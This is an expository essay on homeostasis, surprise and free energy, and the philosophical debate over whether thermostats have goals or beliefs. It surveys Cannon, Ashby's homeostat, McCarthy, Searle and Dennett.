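# Agents that stabilise their environment: whether homeostasis and the search for predictability amount to intelligence

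## Homeostasis, surprise and two questions about stability-seeking agents

Homeostasis means keeping certain variables of a system within set bounds despite disturbances. Mammals do this with body temperature and blood sugar, and a thermostat does it with room temperature. Newer theories, mostly about the brain, describe agents that act to keep their sensory input predictable. Both kinds of system can look purposeful, and sometimes even clever. Physiologists, engineers, neuroscientists and philosophers have disagreed since the 1940s about how seriously to take this appearance.

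James Watt's governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine, is a simple case. One can describe it as an agent that wants the engine to run at a certain speed, watches for departures from that speed, and works the steam valve to correct them. One can also describe it as a mechanism. The engine spins a pair of weights, which swing further apart the faster they turn. As they spread, a linkage narrows the valve opening, so less steam reaches the engine and it slows. Either description lets one predict that the speed will return to its usual value after a jolt, but the mechanical one doesn't require the governor to want or watch for anything.

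In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, founders of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), thought the likeness between such devices and purposeful creatures was real. *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (Bechtel and Bich, 2024) recounts their claim that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, and that only systems with such feedback have purposes of their own. The philosopher Hans Jonas objected in 1953 that a feedback mechanism gets its goal from the larger system around it. For the governor, that system presumably includes the people who want a steady engine.

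### Homeostasis and negative feedback

The physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word "homeostasis" in 1926. He chose the Greek prefix for "similar" rather than "same" because he meant ranges, not fixed values. By his figures, human body temperature normally varies between 36.3 and 37.3 °C over a day. A fall to 24 °C is not necessarily fatal, though it makes activity impossible, and a lasting temperature of 42 to 43 °C is dangerous because certain proteins in nerve cells coagulate. He gave a common range of 70 to 130 milligrams per decilitre for blood sugar. Cannon thought that a variable could fluctuate within such limits, perhaps under simple chemical control, and that the body's more elaborate responses would begin only when it crossed them.

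An essential variable is one that must stay within bounds for the system to survive or to count as working. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who also built a machine that searched for its own stability, gave the idea its standard form. Ashby (1952) notes in *Design for a Brain* that cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, while a drop in his systolic blood pressure from 120 to 30 millimetres of mercury soon kills him. On this definition, a system survives as long as its behaviour takes no essential variable outside its limits. An experimenter can find the essential variables without knowing any physiology, by displacing each variable and seeing which displacements fade and which grow until the animal becomes something very different.

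Negative feedback is action driven by a deviation that reduces the deviation. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, describes it as a loop: a mechanism receives information about the result of its own action, works out a correction from the distance between that result and a goal, and acts to shrink the distance. The goal value is the set point. The physiologist H. T. Hammel wrote the rule for body temperature in 1965 as

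R − R₀ = α(T − T_set)

where R is the body's current metabolic level, R₀ its basal level, T the measured temperature, T_set the set point, and α a constant that fixes the strength and direction of the response. The direction is what makes the feedback negative. Ashby's example is a thermostat set at 37 °C. Push it to 40 °C and one can confidently say that it will stay between, say, 36 and 40 °C from then on. Fit one component backwards, and the loop amplifies every deviation. Nobody can then put a limit on the temperature without bringing in facts such as the melting point of the solder.

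Homeostasis is a result, and negative feedback is one way of achieving it, though many textbooks treat the two as the same thing. Bechtel and Bich argue that the cyberneticists narrowed Cannon's idea to feedback around a fixed set point, and that physiologists have been arguing against this narrow version ever since. The body maintains a higher temperature than usual in fever and a lower one in hibernation. Daily rhythms adjust many variables before any deviation occurs.

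Some critics doubt that the body contains set points. Hammel thought that a region of the hypothalamus worked much like a thermostat, but Andrej Romanovsky argued in 2018 that this region does not compare the current temperature with a reference value. Douglas Ramsay and Stephen Woods keep the term as a metaphor for a value that researchers infer from what an animal defends. On their reading, the set point of body temperature is somewhat like the goal of steady speed attributed to a governor, because an observer infers both by watching what the system resists.

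### Surprise, entropy and free energy

The theories about predictability measure how unexpected an observation is by its surprise, −log p(s), where s is the observation and p(s) is the probability the agent's model gives it. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. An observation with probability 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits, since 1/8 = 2⁻³, and one that the model treats as certain has a surprise of zero. Surprise in this sense has little to do with the emotion. The exact sequence of heads and tails in a hundred fair coin tosses has a surprise of 100 bits but rarely startles anyone. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, prefer the word "surprisal" for this reason.

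The probability p(s) can be read in two ways. It can be the frequency of an observation s in the habitat where a species does well, so air is surprising for a fish because fish are rarely in air. It can also be the agent's own prediction. The two can differ, because a fish with a bad model could find air unsurprising and still die in it. The formal theory needs the agent's own prediction, since no organism has access to the true frequencies. This prediction comes from a generative model, which consists of the probabilities p(x, s) that the agent assigns to observations s together with their hidden causes x.

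Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution, and measures how unpredictable it is. A sensor with eight equally likely readings has an entropy of 3 bits. A sensor that gives one reading seven times in eight, and another the rest of the time, has an entropy of about 0.54 bits, although its rare reading still has a surprise of 3 bits. Low entropy therefore means that a system spends most of its time in few states. *From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference* (2025) characterises living things this way. If the agent's model differs from the actual frequencies, its average surprise is higher than the entropy.

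An agent usually cannot calculate its surprise. To get p(s) it would have to add up p(x, s) over every possible cause of what it senses, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially. The free energy principle, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, puts a computable quantity in the place of surprise:

F = KL(q(x) || p(x|s)) − log p(s)

Here q(x) is the agent's current guess, a set of probabilities over the causes. The posterior, p(x|s), is the set of probabilities over the causes after s arrives, calculated by applying Bayes' rule to the agent's own model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the guess is from the posterior. It is the average of log[q(x)/p(x|s)], weighted by q(x). The last term is the surprise.

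F is never lower than surprise, because the divergence is never negative. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The average of log[p(x|s)/q(x)], weighted by q(x), is therefore at most the logarithm of the sum of p(x|s), which is at most log 1, or zero. The divergence is minus that average, so it is zero or more. It is zero only when the guess equals the posterior, and F then equals surprise.

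The agent can compute F, even though the formula contains quantities that it cannot compute. Since p(x|s) multiplied by p(s) is p(x, s), the two terms combine, and F becomes the average under q(x) of log[q(x)/p(x, s)]. This average depends only on the guess q(x) and the generative model p(x, s), and the agent has both.

Suppose a thermometer gives a low reading, and an agent's model allows two causes, an open window and a broken heater. The model gives each cause a probability of 1/16 of occurring together with this reading. The reading then has probability 1/8 and a surprise of 3 bits, and the posterior probability of each cause is 1/2. If the agent is sure the window is open, its free energy is 4 bits. If it changes its guess to half and half, free energy falls to 3 bits, while surprise stays at 3 bits. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) argues that an agent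 minimising free energy generally minimises an upper bound on surprise and may leave surprise itself unchanged, contrary to the common statement that it minimises surprise.

### Predictive processing and active inference

Predictive processing is the family of theories on which the brain's main work is to reduce errors in predicting its input. An older picture has perception build up from the senses, feature by feature. In predictive processing the higher levels of the brain send predictions down, and the lower levels send back the mismatches. If the probabilities involved are narrow bell curves, then free energy turns, as Buckley and colleagues show, into a sum of squared prediction errors. For a single quantity, and leaving out terms that do not depend on the errors, it is

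(s − m)²/2v + (m − m₀)²/2w

where s is the sensory reading, m the brain's estimate, m₀ the value that it expected beforehand, v the variance of the reading (how noisy it is) and w the variance of the expectation (how loosely the brain holds it). Take an animal that expects a body temperature of 37 °C and gets a reading of 35, with both variances equal to 1. The sum is smallest at an estimate of 36, where it equals 1. Supporters of predictive processing disagree about its reach. As Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, reports, some take it to explain how living things organise themselves in general, and others confine it to the brain or to part of what the brain does.

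Active inference is the theory that agents reduce free energy both by revising beliefs and by acting to make predictions come true. In the example, an estimate of 36 leaves an error of one degree on either side, and no further change of belief can remove both errors. Shivering can remove them by raising the reading to 37, at which point reading, estimate and expectation agree and the sum drops to zero. The expectation therefore acts as a set point. The pressure to act equals the gap between 37 and 35 divided by v + w, so the more firmly the animal holds the expectation (the smaller w is), the more it changes its body rather than its belief.

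Active inference thus treats wanting as a kind of expecting. Buckley and colleagues state that this assumes the expectations favour the organism's survival, perhaps because evolution shaped them. Many philosophers are suspicious of replacing desires with expectations. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) report critics' argument that probabilistic beliefs cannot explain motivation without desires. This argument relies on the dark room problem, the objection that an agent that minimises surprise should find a dark, unchanging place and stay there.

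### A steady variable and a predictable world

Holding a chosen variable at a set point is a different aim from making observations predictable, whatever they are. An animal starving at a steady rate, for example, loses about the same weight each day, finds no food where it found none yesterday, and can have an excellent model of its own decline. Its surprise is low, even though its energy reserves are falling towards a level at which it will predictably die.

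Homeostasis can also be intact while surprise is high. When someone walks through gusty weather, their core temperature stays near 37 °C, but surprise at the skin is high because nobody could forecast its irregular warming and cooling in detail. Entropy also doesn't depend on which value a variable has. A body temperature fixed at 37 °C and one fixed at 24 °C both have zero entropy, but on Cannon's figures an animal at 24 °C can't get up.

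The free energy principle joins the two aims, homeostasis and predictability, through the generative model. If the model assigns high probability to being well fed and low probability to starvation, each hungry day is surprising, however regular hunger is. This works, but the homeostatic bounds are now part of the model's probability distribution, p, and somebody or something had to put them there. It also matters which parts of the model are allowed to change with experience. If a starving animal learns to expect hunger, hunger becomes less surprising and the animal has less reason to look for food.

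An agent that does seek predictability has three ways to cut its surprise. Take a man whose upstairs neighbour plays the drums at odd hours. He can:

- revise the prediction, by learning when the drumming tends to come;
- move somewhere quiet, such as a friend's flat;
- change the surroundings, by talking the neighbour into stopping or by soundproofing the ceiling.

A better model can reduce his average surprise only as far as the entropy of the drumming he hears, so if the neighbour plays at random there is soon nothing left to learn. Moving and soundproofing lower that entropy. Learning also doesn't correct an essential variable such as body temperature, so a freezing animal that comes to expect the cold is still freezing.

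The distinction between moving away and changing the surroundings is not sharp. Ashby suggested treating the animal as the fixed point and describing the environment as moving around it. A dog that lifts its paw off a sharp stone then makes a large change in its environment, and a frog that jumps off the bank into water moves from an environment governed by mechanics to one governed by hydrodynamics. Similarly, moving to a quiet flat and soundproofing against a noisy neighbour have the same effect on an agent's sensors. An observer would see the move as retreat and the soundproofing as control, and only the soundproofing alters the building.

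### Two questions for every case

One question is whether the intelligence belongs to the agent or to its designer. In the governor's case, the people who built the engine chose the speed and worked out the linkage. Homeostasis can also arise without anyone choosing the result. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, gives the example of the balance of power between states, which presumably no country wants for itself. Attributing beliefs to a system doesn't settle the question either. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can read beliefs about the environment into any system that regulates successfully, though the beliefs may be trivial and a different observer may attribute different ones. Friston's principle is similarly broad. According to *Some interesting observations on the free energy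 principle* (2020), anything that settles into a steady state away from equilibrium "can be construed as performing an elemental sort of Bayesian inference". The same paper adds that when researchers engineer such systems, the priors in the generative model define the steady state. Much of an artificial agent's apparent good sense may come from those priors, so one has to check who supplied them.

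A pure regulator has nothing to correct when nothing disturbs it. In Hammel's equation, the right-hand side is zero at the set point, so the body makes no special effort. The machine may still be running, since, as Ashby pointed out, a governor at rest implies a running engine. For an animal, the calm is temporary anyway, because its cells keep burning fuel, its reserves drift towards their lower bound, and it eventually has to go out and eat.

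## The thermostat: when a regulator is credited with goals and beliefs

People who argue over whether machines can have goals or beliefs often discuss the household thermostat because it is easy to understand and is about the simplest device that acts on what it senses. If a thermostat literally has goals and beliefs, many other things probably do too; otherwise, someone has to explain what the thermostat lacks.

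### Purpose as feedback

The cyberneticists' own example was a torpedo. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, never mention thermostats. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. They proposed to study any object, living or not, by its inputs and outputs alone, leaving its internal structure aside. They then sorted behaviour by a series of divisions:

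- Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive otherwise. A soaring bird is passive, because it only steers by energy that stays in the air.
- Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which means a final condition where the object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. Otherwise it is random.
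- Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal modify it while it is going on. A frog's strike at a fly is too fast for that.
- Feedback behaviour is predictive if the object extrapolates. An amoeba just follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be.

Predictions can also be of a higher or lower order. The cat has to foresee one path, while a person throwing a stone at a moving target has to foresee both the stone's path and the target's. Rosenblueth and colleagues speculated that humans might be capable of quite high orders of prediction and other mammals limited to low ones.

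Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admitted that it is vague to call behaviour purposeful when it "may be interpreted" as directed at a goal, but they thought this definition still ruled out some machines. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it isn't heading for any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random. They held that a torpedo that steers towards its target is intrinsically purposeful.

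By the letter of the 1943 definitions, a thermostat's behaviour is passive, because the box on the wall supplies none of the heat and only controls energy that stays in the furnace. The question of purpose therefore doesn't arise. The thermostat and furnace together are active, since they burn their own fuel. An observer may interpret their behaviour as directed to a certain room temperature, and signals from the room modify that behaviour as it goes on. The pair is therefore a purposeful feedback machine of the non-predictive sort, like the amoeba.

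Even a simple machine can have purpose in this sense, and Rosenblueth and colleagues did not claim that it takes any thought. They wanted the concept because it suggested hypotheses. A machine that chases a moving light may correct too strongly each time it overshoots, so that it swings past the light by more and more. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, do something similar when they lift a glass of water to their mouths. The hand swings more widely as the glass gets near, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. This is a good example of how the analogy can lead to a hypothesis, though the analogy rests mainly on feedback, and one could state the hypothesis without using the word "purpose".

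### Three beliefs and one goal

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) extended the question from goals to beliefs. He considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. In his view, ascription is most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure we know very incompletely.

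McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat off when the temperature is a degree above the setting, turns it on when the temperature is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it as it is. He ascribed to it only three possible beliefs ("The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK") and one goal, that the room should be OK. On his account, it has no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo or whether the heat is on, and it doesn't believe that it believes the room is too hot. The lack of an opinion about the heat makes sense because the ascribed belief can be the same whether the heat is on or off. With a setting of 20 °C, the heat is on at 20 °C if the room is warming up from 19 and off if it is cooling down from 21, but the ascribed belief is "The room is OK" both times.

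McCarthy wrote B(s, p) for the claim that a machine in state s believes the sentence p, and gave criteria for choosing B so that such ascriptions would not be arbitrary. The beliefs should be fairly consistent, change sensibly as information comes in, and make the machine's behaviour rational in the light of its goals. If two sets of beliefs account for the same behaviour, the smaller set is better. So nobody should ascribe beliefs to a stone, because beliefs would not help to explain anything it does.

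McCarthy conceded that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to thermostats in order to study them, and that he was making the claim partly as a provocation. But he saw a modest benefit in it, because the three beliefs stay the same across thermostats that measure and represent temperature in different ways. He also gave an example from his own house, where it was too hot upstairs. One possible explanation was that the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, and another was that the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. The actual cause was a stuck valve, which had kept a controller from shutting off the hot water. The vocabulary of belief helped to sort the possible faults, and it also showed that the system had no way to register that the attempt had failed. The family got round the fault by switching everything off until the house was cold and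 then letting both floors warm up together. The control system was physically able to do the same, but in McCarthy's words it lacked the "knowledge" or the "will".

McCarthy wrote that we can ascribe to a thermostat the belief that the room is too cold without having to say that it understands the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" is part of our language, not the thermostat's.

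### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, found even the modest version absurd. People do say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, or that a door knows when to open. Searle explained this by saying that our tools extend our purposes, so we find it natural to describe them in terms that are literally true only of ourselves. He did not think this habit shows anything about what the tools are like.

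Searle stated against McCarthy, expressly "without argument", that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that any theory on which thermostats do have them is false. He did give something like a reason, which was that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious, and it is hard to see what any of these would mean for a piece of metal on the wall. He also worried about where such ascriptions would end, because a science of the mind has to distinguish minds from livers and adding machines, and it can't do that if thermostats have beliefs in the same sense as our children do.

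McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that he had never meant to include all machinery. He argued that ascribing beliefs to a system is useful only when it is the best way for somebody to express what they know about it. This excludes telephones and light switches, but sometimes includes thermostats. For example, a child who is told that holding a candle under a thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace, can then predict what will happen. He compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody needs a number system for sets with no members or one member, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be awkward.

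This answers the worry about telephones, but not Searle's main objection, that usefulness to an observer is the wrong test. He wanted the difference between minds and other things to lie in the things themselves. The candle example shows that talking about beliefs helps a child, though a heating engineer can do without it.

### Dennett's richer thermostat

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, tried to keep the predictive test without making belief a matter of taste. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, one predicts from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. In the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given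 its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on them. Dennett argued that anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in quantity from the intentional stance really is a believer.

An obvious difficulty with the intentional stance is that it seems to work even on furniture. We could suppose that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett excluded the lectern because we already knew it would do nothing and made up beliefs to fit, so the stance gave us no new predictive power. The case for a thermostat is slightly stronger, because the stance helps people with no mechanical aptitude predict what it will do, though engineers don't need it.

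Dennett denied that belief depends on how clever the observer is. He imagined Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They would still miss something real if they did not notice that countless different movements would have placed the same order for 500 shares, with the same effect on the market. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* puts a related condition on the stance, using the example of an animal that seeks food in many ways, set off by different sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers all of these cases and only them, but in each one the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A simple thermostat fails a condition like this because one mechanism explains every time it switches the heat.

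Dennett himself called the thermostat about as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention. He argued that the device has no concept of heat or of a boiler, so it is too generous to grant it half a dozen beliefs (more than McCarthy allowed), such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. The same control mechanism, attached to other sensors and outputs, will regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. At most, one can ascribe to it a belief that some A is too F, where A and F are unspecified.

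Dennett then imagined giving the thermostat an eye that can make out people huddled and shivering, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. He added enough geography for it to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He also let it choose its fuel, buy from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs without a change to its internal organisation. Eventually its internal states make sense on practically only one interpretation, and Dennett held that the device then has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in.

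Searle had already rejected this kind of remedy. In his paper's thought experiment, the Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols so well that outsiders take his answers for a native speaker's. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding. He then imagined the room inside a robot, where some of the symbols come from a camera and others move the legs. The man doesn't know this, and he still understands nothing but his rules. McCarthy replied that the man may well not understand Chinese, but the process he carries out does, provided it meets certain other conditions.

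Searle, McCarthy and Dennett hardly differ about the plain thermostat. Searle ascribed no understanding to it, McCarthy saw no need to, and Dennett denied that it has the concepts the beliefs would require. They disagreed about whether "belief" is still the right word for what it does have and, much more seriously, about whether enough connections to the world would ever amount to understanding. Searle's confidence about the thermostat doesn't depend on the Chinese room, and Dennett's water tank example supports it better than the reason Searle gave.

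### From a steady room to an understanding thermostat

An observer who hasn't read any of this can still end up crediting the thermostat with intelligence. Spelled out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The room stays near 20 °C, although the weather changes and people open doors.
2. If a device keeps a variable steady against disturbances, then keeping it steady is the device's goal.
3. If a device reliably reaches its goal in changing conditions, then it understands those conditions well enough to pick the right action.
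4. So the thermostat understands, in a small way, that rooms get cold and that furnaces warm them.

The observation about the room holds if there have been disturbances and the device is what counters them. A cellar keeps much the same temperature all year without any such device, because of the earth around it.

The inference to a goal is acceptable in the thin sense of 1943, but it leaves open whose goal it is and what the goal is. On the first question, Jonas would presumably have pointed to the people who live in the house. The second arises because the room and the sensor normally warm and cool together, so one can describe the goal in terms of either temperature. But if a candle keeps the sensor at 30 °C while the room is at 12 °C, the furnace stays off and the room gets colder. The thermostat regulates the temperature of its sensor, and it normally regulates the room's as well because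 somebody put the sensor where the two temperatures match closely enough.

The faulty inference is the one from success to understanding. Reliable success requires the right action to follow each reading, which either an agent's understanding or a competent installer can ensure. The thermostat only compares one reading with two thresholds, and little in that comparison is specific to rooms, since the same mechanism would also succeed in the water tank. When the valve stuck, the thermostat didn't detect that the house wasn't responding, which something that understood the valve's purpose might have noticed. Virgo and colleagues' theorem doesn't justify the inference either, because the beliefs that an observer can always attribute to a successful regulator may be trivial.

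Success can still be evidence of understanding, and it is stronger evidence when conditions vary in ways that no installer could have planned for. Dennett's additions introduce this kind of variation.

### Yardsticks of intelligence

Researchers have proposed several definitions that are more exact than the observer's hunch. In 2007 the AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter reviewed many existing definitions and condensed them into one, which defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By this measure the thermostat scores above zero, because it works in large and small rooms and in mild and bitter weather. But it fails wherever turning its output on doesn't warm its sensor, which includes almost every environment that isn't a heated building.

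Even within buildings, a thermostat's score depends largely on other equipment. Suppose a house loses 200 watts for every degree it is warmer than the outdoors, and has a 6-kilowatt furnace. The furnace can keep the house 30 degrees warmer than the outdoors, so a thermostat set at 20 °C succeeds down to an outdoor temperature of −10 °C. With a 9-kilowatt furnace, the same thermostat succeeds down to −25 °C. Measuring results can separate the regulator's contribution from the equipment's only if we compare regulators that use the same equipment.

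Some researchers in the predictive-processing tradition identify biological intelligence with accurate prediction. In their view, an organism controls its situation well because it predicts well, using its body to keep testing its predictions, and it can adapt what it has learned to the details of a new context. They accept that a thermostat's set point can be read as a prediction. If so, the thermostat makes only one prediction, for instance that the reading will be 20 °C, and never revises it. If the room is at 14 °C on a winter morning, the prediction is six degrees too high. It comes true only because the furnace heats the room, much as, in active inference, a cold animal makes its prediction of warmth come true by shivering.

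A tick on a plant lets go when it detects a chemical that mammals give off, because an animal is probably underneath. If it misses, it has to spend energy climbing back up. The smell is evidence of something the tick hasn't reached yet, so the accuracy of its response matters. McCarthy's thermostat does nothing similar. A thermostat that learned that the house takes forty minutes to warm up, and started the furnace at 6:20 so that the house was warm by 7:00, would do better by this measure. It would do better still if it could cope with being moved to another house.

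Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020) set a harder test for cognition in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*. The paper responds to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's thesis that cognition evolved to coordinate behaviour with complex environments. On a liberal reading of that thesis, even bacteria are cognitive, since they adjust their behaviour to the cues around them. Corcoran and colleagues argue that cognition takes more than flexible behaviour, and that a cognitive agent must be able to detach itself from the present and consider counterfactual possibilities, meaning situations other than the one it is in.

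The thermostat fails this test. To pass, it would have to compare, before acting, how warm the room would be in an hour with the furnace on and with it off. It has only the current reading and the furnace state set by its last signal. The test is for cognition rather than intelligence in general, and many living things presumably fail it too. Corcoran and colleagues also caution that, within their own framework, describing a system as minimising free energy doesn't show that it carries out any such computation. They leave open whether the free energy principle is more than a useful way of describing and predicting behaviour, a kind of intentional stance.

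### A mind made of governors

Even if a single feedback loop has very little intelligence, many of them together might make up a mind. The pseudonymous bloggers Slime Mold Time Mold defended a view like this in *The Mind in the Wheel*, a fourteen-part series on psychology finished in 2025. Their basic unit is the "governor", a feedback loop with an input signal, a comparator and an error signal. A hunger governor, for example, tracks the body's energy stores and produces a hunger signal when they are too low. In their view, these error signals are what we call emotions, and correcting an error produces happiness. Governors compete by voting for actions, and a gate blocks votes that are too weak to be worth acting on.

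In a long reply, Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes about brain-like AI, agreed that innate drives and homeostatic feedback are real and important. But he didn't think the brain needs a single grand theory, any more than the body needs one that covers both the shoulder joint and the kidneys.

Some of Byrnes's objections are about anatomy. A well-studied group of neurons in the hypothalamus responds to a hormone from the empty stomach, another from the full gut and a third from fat cells. These neurons affect hunger, pain tolerance and how much energy the animal spends on keeping warm. Byrnes counted this as feedback control in a broad sense, but he could find a set point and a comparator in it only by stretching the terms. Physiologists have raised much the same objection to the cyberneticists' version of Cannon's ideas.

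Other objections concern emotion. An error signal should lead to behaviour that reduces the error, yet angry people often look for more reasons to be angry, and anxious people brood. Happiness isn't an error signal either, and Slime Mold Time Mold accepted that it therefore isn't an emotion. The pleasure of eating when hungry can be described as correcting an error, but Byrnes found this account nearly empty when applied to all pleasure, since a beautiful view would then have to correct a shortage of beautiful views. He prefers to treat pleasure as a signal that something good is happening, with correcting an imbalance as one important case.

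The most damaging example, to my mind at least as the dispute stands, is a very ordinary one.

Byrnes sometimes avoids drinking water so that he won't need to pee later. The governor for that need currently has an error of zero, so it should have no vote, though he added that he might be misunderstanding this part of the theory. A defender could feed the governor a forecast of the bladder's future state, but something would have to produce the forecast and work out that drinking less would change it. Both tasks require considering situations other than the present one, which a comparator doesn't do. In Byrnes's own account, the brain compares whole plans. Mild hunger counts slightly in favour of going out for a meal but is outweighed by the comfort of staying in, so no gate is needed.

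The two sides also disagree about people whose lives contain few errors to correct. Slime Mold Time Mold infer that someone who controls their life so well that they are never very hungry, cold or lonely will produce very little happiness and end up depressed. Byrnes doubts this and asks for statistics. As he understands it, depression often begins with something going wrong, such as a bereavement. The prediction follows from using the thermostat as a model of motivation and could be tested, but neither side offers data.

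### Checks to make on any regulator

For a system more complicated than a thermostat, it helps to start by listing what the designer supplied. A thermostat's designer chooses the variable, the sensor's location and the two thresholds, and connects the device so that a low reading turns the heat on. The occupant supplies the setting, which leaves nothing for the device to find out. For a system that learns, the list should also include whatever counts as success in its training, any expectations built into its generative model, and the range of situations it trained in. One can then remove or reverse an item and see whether the system compensates. If an electrician swaps the thermostat's contacts so that cold turns the furnace off, the thermostat will never correct the fault.

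A thermostat can handle one kind of environmental change but not another. A colder night changes the size of the disturbance, and the thermostat can still regulate the temperature. Moving its sensor next to a sunny window, or connecting its output to a fan, changes how its actions affect what it senses. Adjusting to that would take something closer to learning, so testing a thermostat only against changes in the weather makes it look more adaptable than it is.

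The remaining check is to remove the disturbances. A thermostat then does nothing, as its owners want, but an animal still has to find food. It also matters why the disturbances stopped. A thermostat can't leave a draughty room for a calmer one, but an agent that can move and acts to keep its observations predictable might look for a place where nothing happens.

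## Ashby's homeostat: a machine that searched for its own stability

A thermostat with swapped contacts will keep heating a hot room until the fuel runs out. Ashby wanted a machine that could correct this kind of fault by itself, because he thought animals do so whenever they learn. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may spit at it, stalk it or walk almost into it, but later it settles at a distance where it is neither too hot nor too cold. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby asked why learning usually improves behaviour, even though the nerve cells involved have no information about fires.

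Ashby gave the example of an engine driver who must close the throttle at a red signal and open it at a green one. If the driver crosses to the other side of the cab, the elbow movement that used to close the throttle now opens it. No nerve cell's activity is correct on its own, so a designer who wants to build a brain can't specify the correct behaviour part by part. Ashby therefore left much of the wiring to chance and added a mechanism that changes it whenever the results are bad.

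### Four magnets and four switches

Ashby first wrote about the homeostat in his notebooks on 19 November 1946, according to Haug's *The Thinking Machine* (2016). He built it from military surplus parts and had it working in 1948. It had four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top that acted as a needle and could swing to either side of a central position. A wire on the magnet dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, so the voltage it picked up depended on the magnet's position. The unit converted this voltage into an output current, which was zero when the magnet was at the centre and grew roughly in proportion to the deviation.

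Each unit sent its current to the other three and could also feed it back to itself. Each incoming current passed through two controls, one for its direction and one for its strength, and then through a coil that pushed the receiving unit's magnet one way or the other. With four units, four incoming currents per unit and two controls per current, there were 32 settings to choose.

Some settings produced negative feedback across the whole machine, so if Ashby pushed one magnet aside, all four moved and the currents brought them back to the centre. Other settings amplified every deviation, and the magnets moved away from the centre faster and faster. As described so far, the machine was a regulator that somebody had to adjust by hand.

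Ashby then handed some of the adjusting over to the machine. He gave each unit a stepping switch with 25 positions, and wired the positions to connection values that he had taken from a published table of random numbers. It worked like this:

1. While a magnet stayed within about 45 degrees of the centre, its unit's switch did nothing.
2. When the magnet swung further than that, a relay closed and the switch moved to its next position, which changed the unit's incoming connections.
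3. The switch then waited for two or three seconds, so that the new connections had time to take effect.
4. If the magnet was still out of bounds, the switch moved on again.
5. Once all the magnets stayed within bounds, the switches stopped and the latest connections remained in place.

The search was random only in that the values came from a table of random numbers. Ashby pointed out that the positions of the four magnets and four switches at any moment determined everything the machine did next.

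Ashby's text gives the homeostat 390,625 (25⁴) combinations, from four switches with 25 positions each. At one step every two or three seconds, it would take between nine and fourteen days to go through them all. In the simplest trials he described, with only one switch in play, the machine needed between one and four steps. The length of a random search depends mainly on the proportion of settings that work. If one setting in four is stable, the machine will need about four tries on average, whether it has 25 settings or 390,625. A single unit that feeds back only to itself is easy to stabilise, because any setting with a negative sign will work. The total number of combinations is therefore a count of the different machines the homeostat could become, and a poor guide to how hard it was to find a good one.

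### Ultrastability: an acting loop and a rewiring loop

Ashby called a system of this kind ultrastable. In his lectures, Di Paolo (2006) draws it as two feedback loops. In the first, an organism senses its surroundings, acts on them and senses the result. The second runs from the essential variables to the parameters that govern how the organism acts. These parameters stay fixed while the essential variables are in bounds, and change when one goes out of bounds. If the whole system then finds a new equilibrium, it has adapted.

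In the homeostat, the currents between the magnets form the acting loop, and the relays and stepping switches form the rewiring loop. The observer decides which part is the organism and which is the environment. Ashby could treat one unit as a small animal and the other three as its world, or the other way round.

An ordinary automatic pilot has only the acting loop. When the plane rolls to the right, the device must move the ailerons, the hinged flaps on the wings, to roll it back to the left. If a mechanic connects the ailerons the wrong way round, the device will make a small roll larger and never correct the error. Ashby argued that a homeostat in its place would make the same mistake at first, but the growing roll would soon carry a magnet past its limit, and the switches would then change the connections until the plane levelled. Presumably the plane would have to be high enough not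 to crash before this happened.

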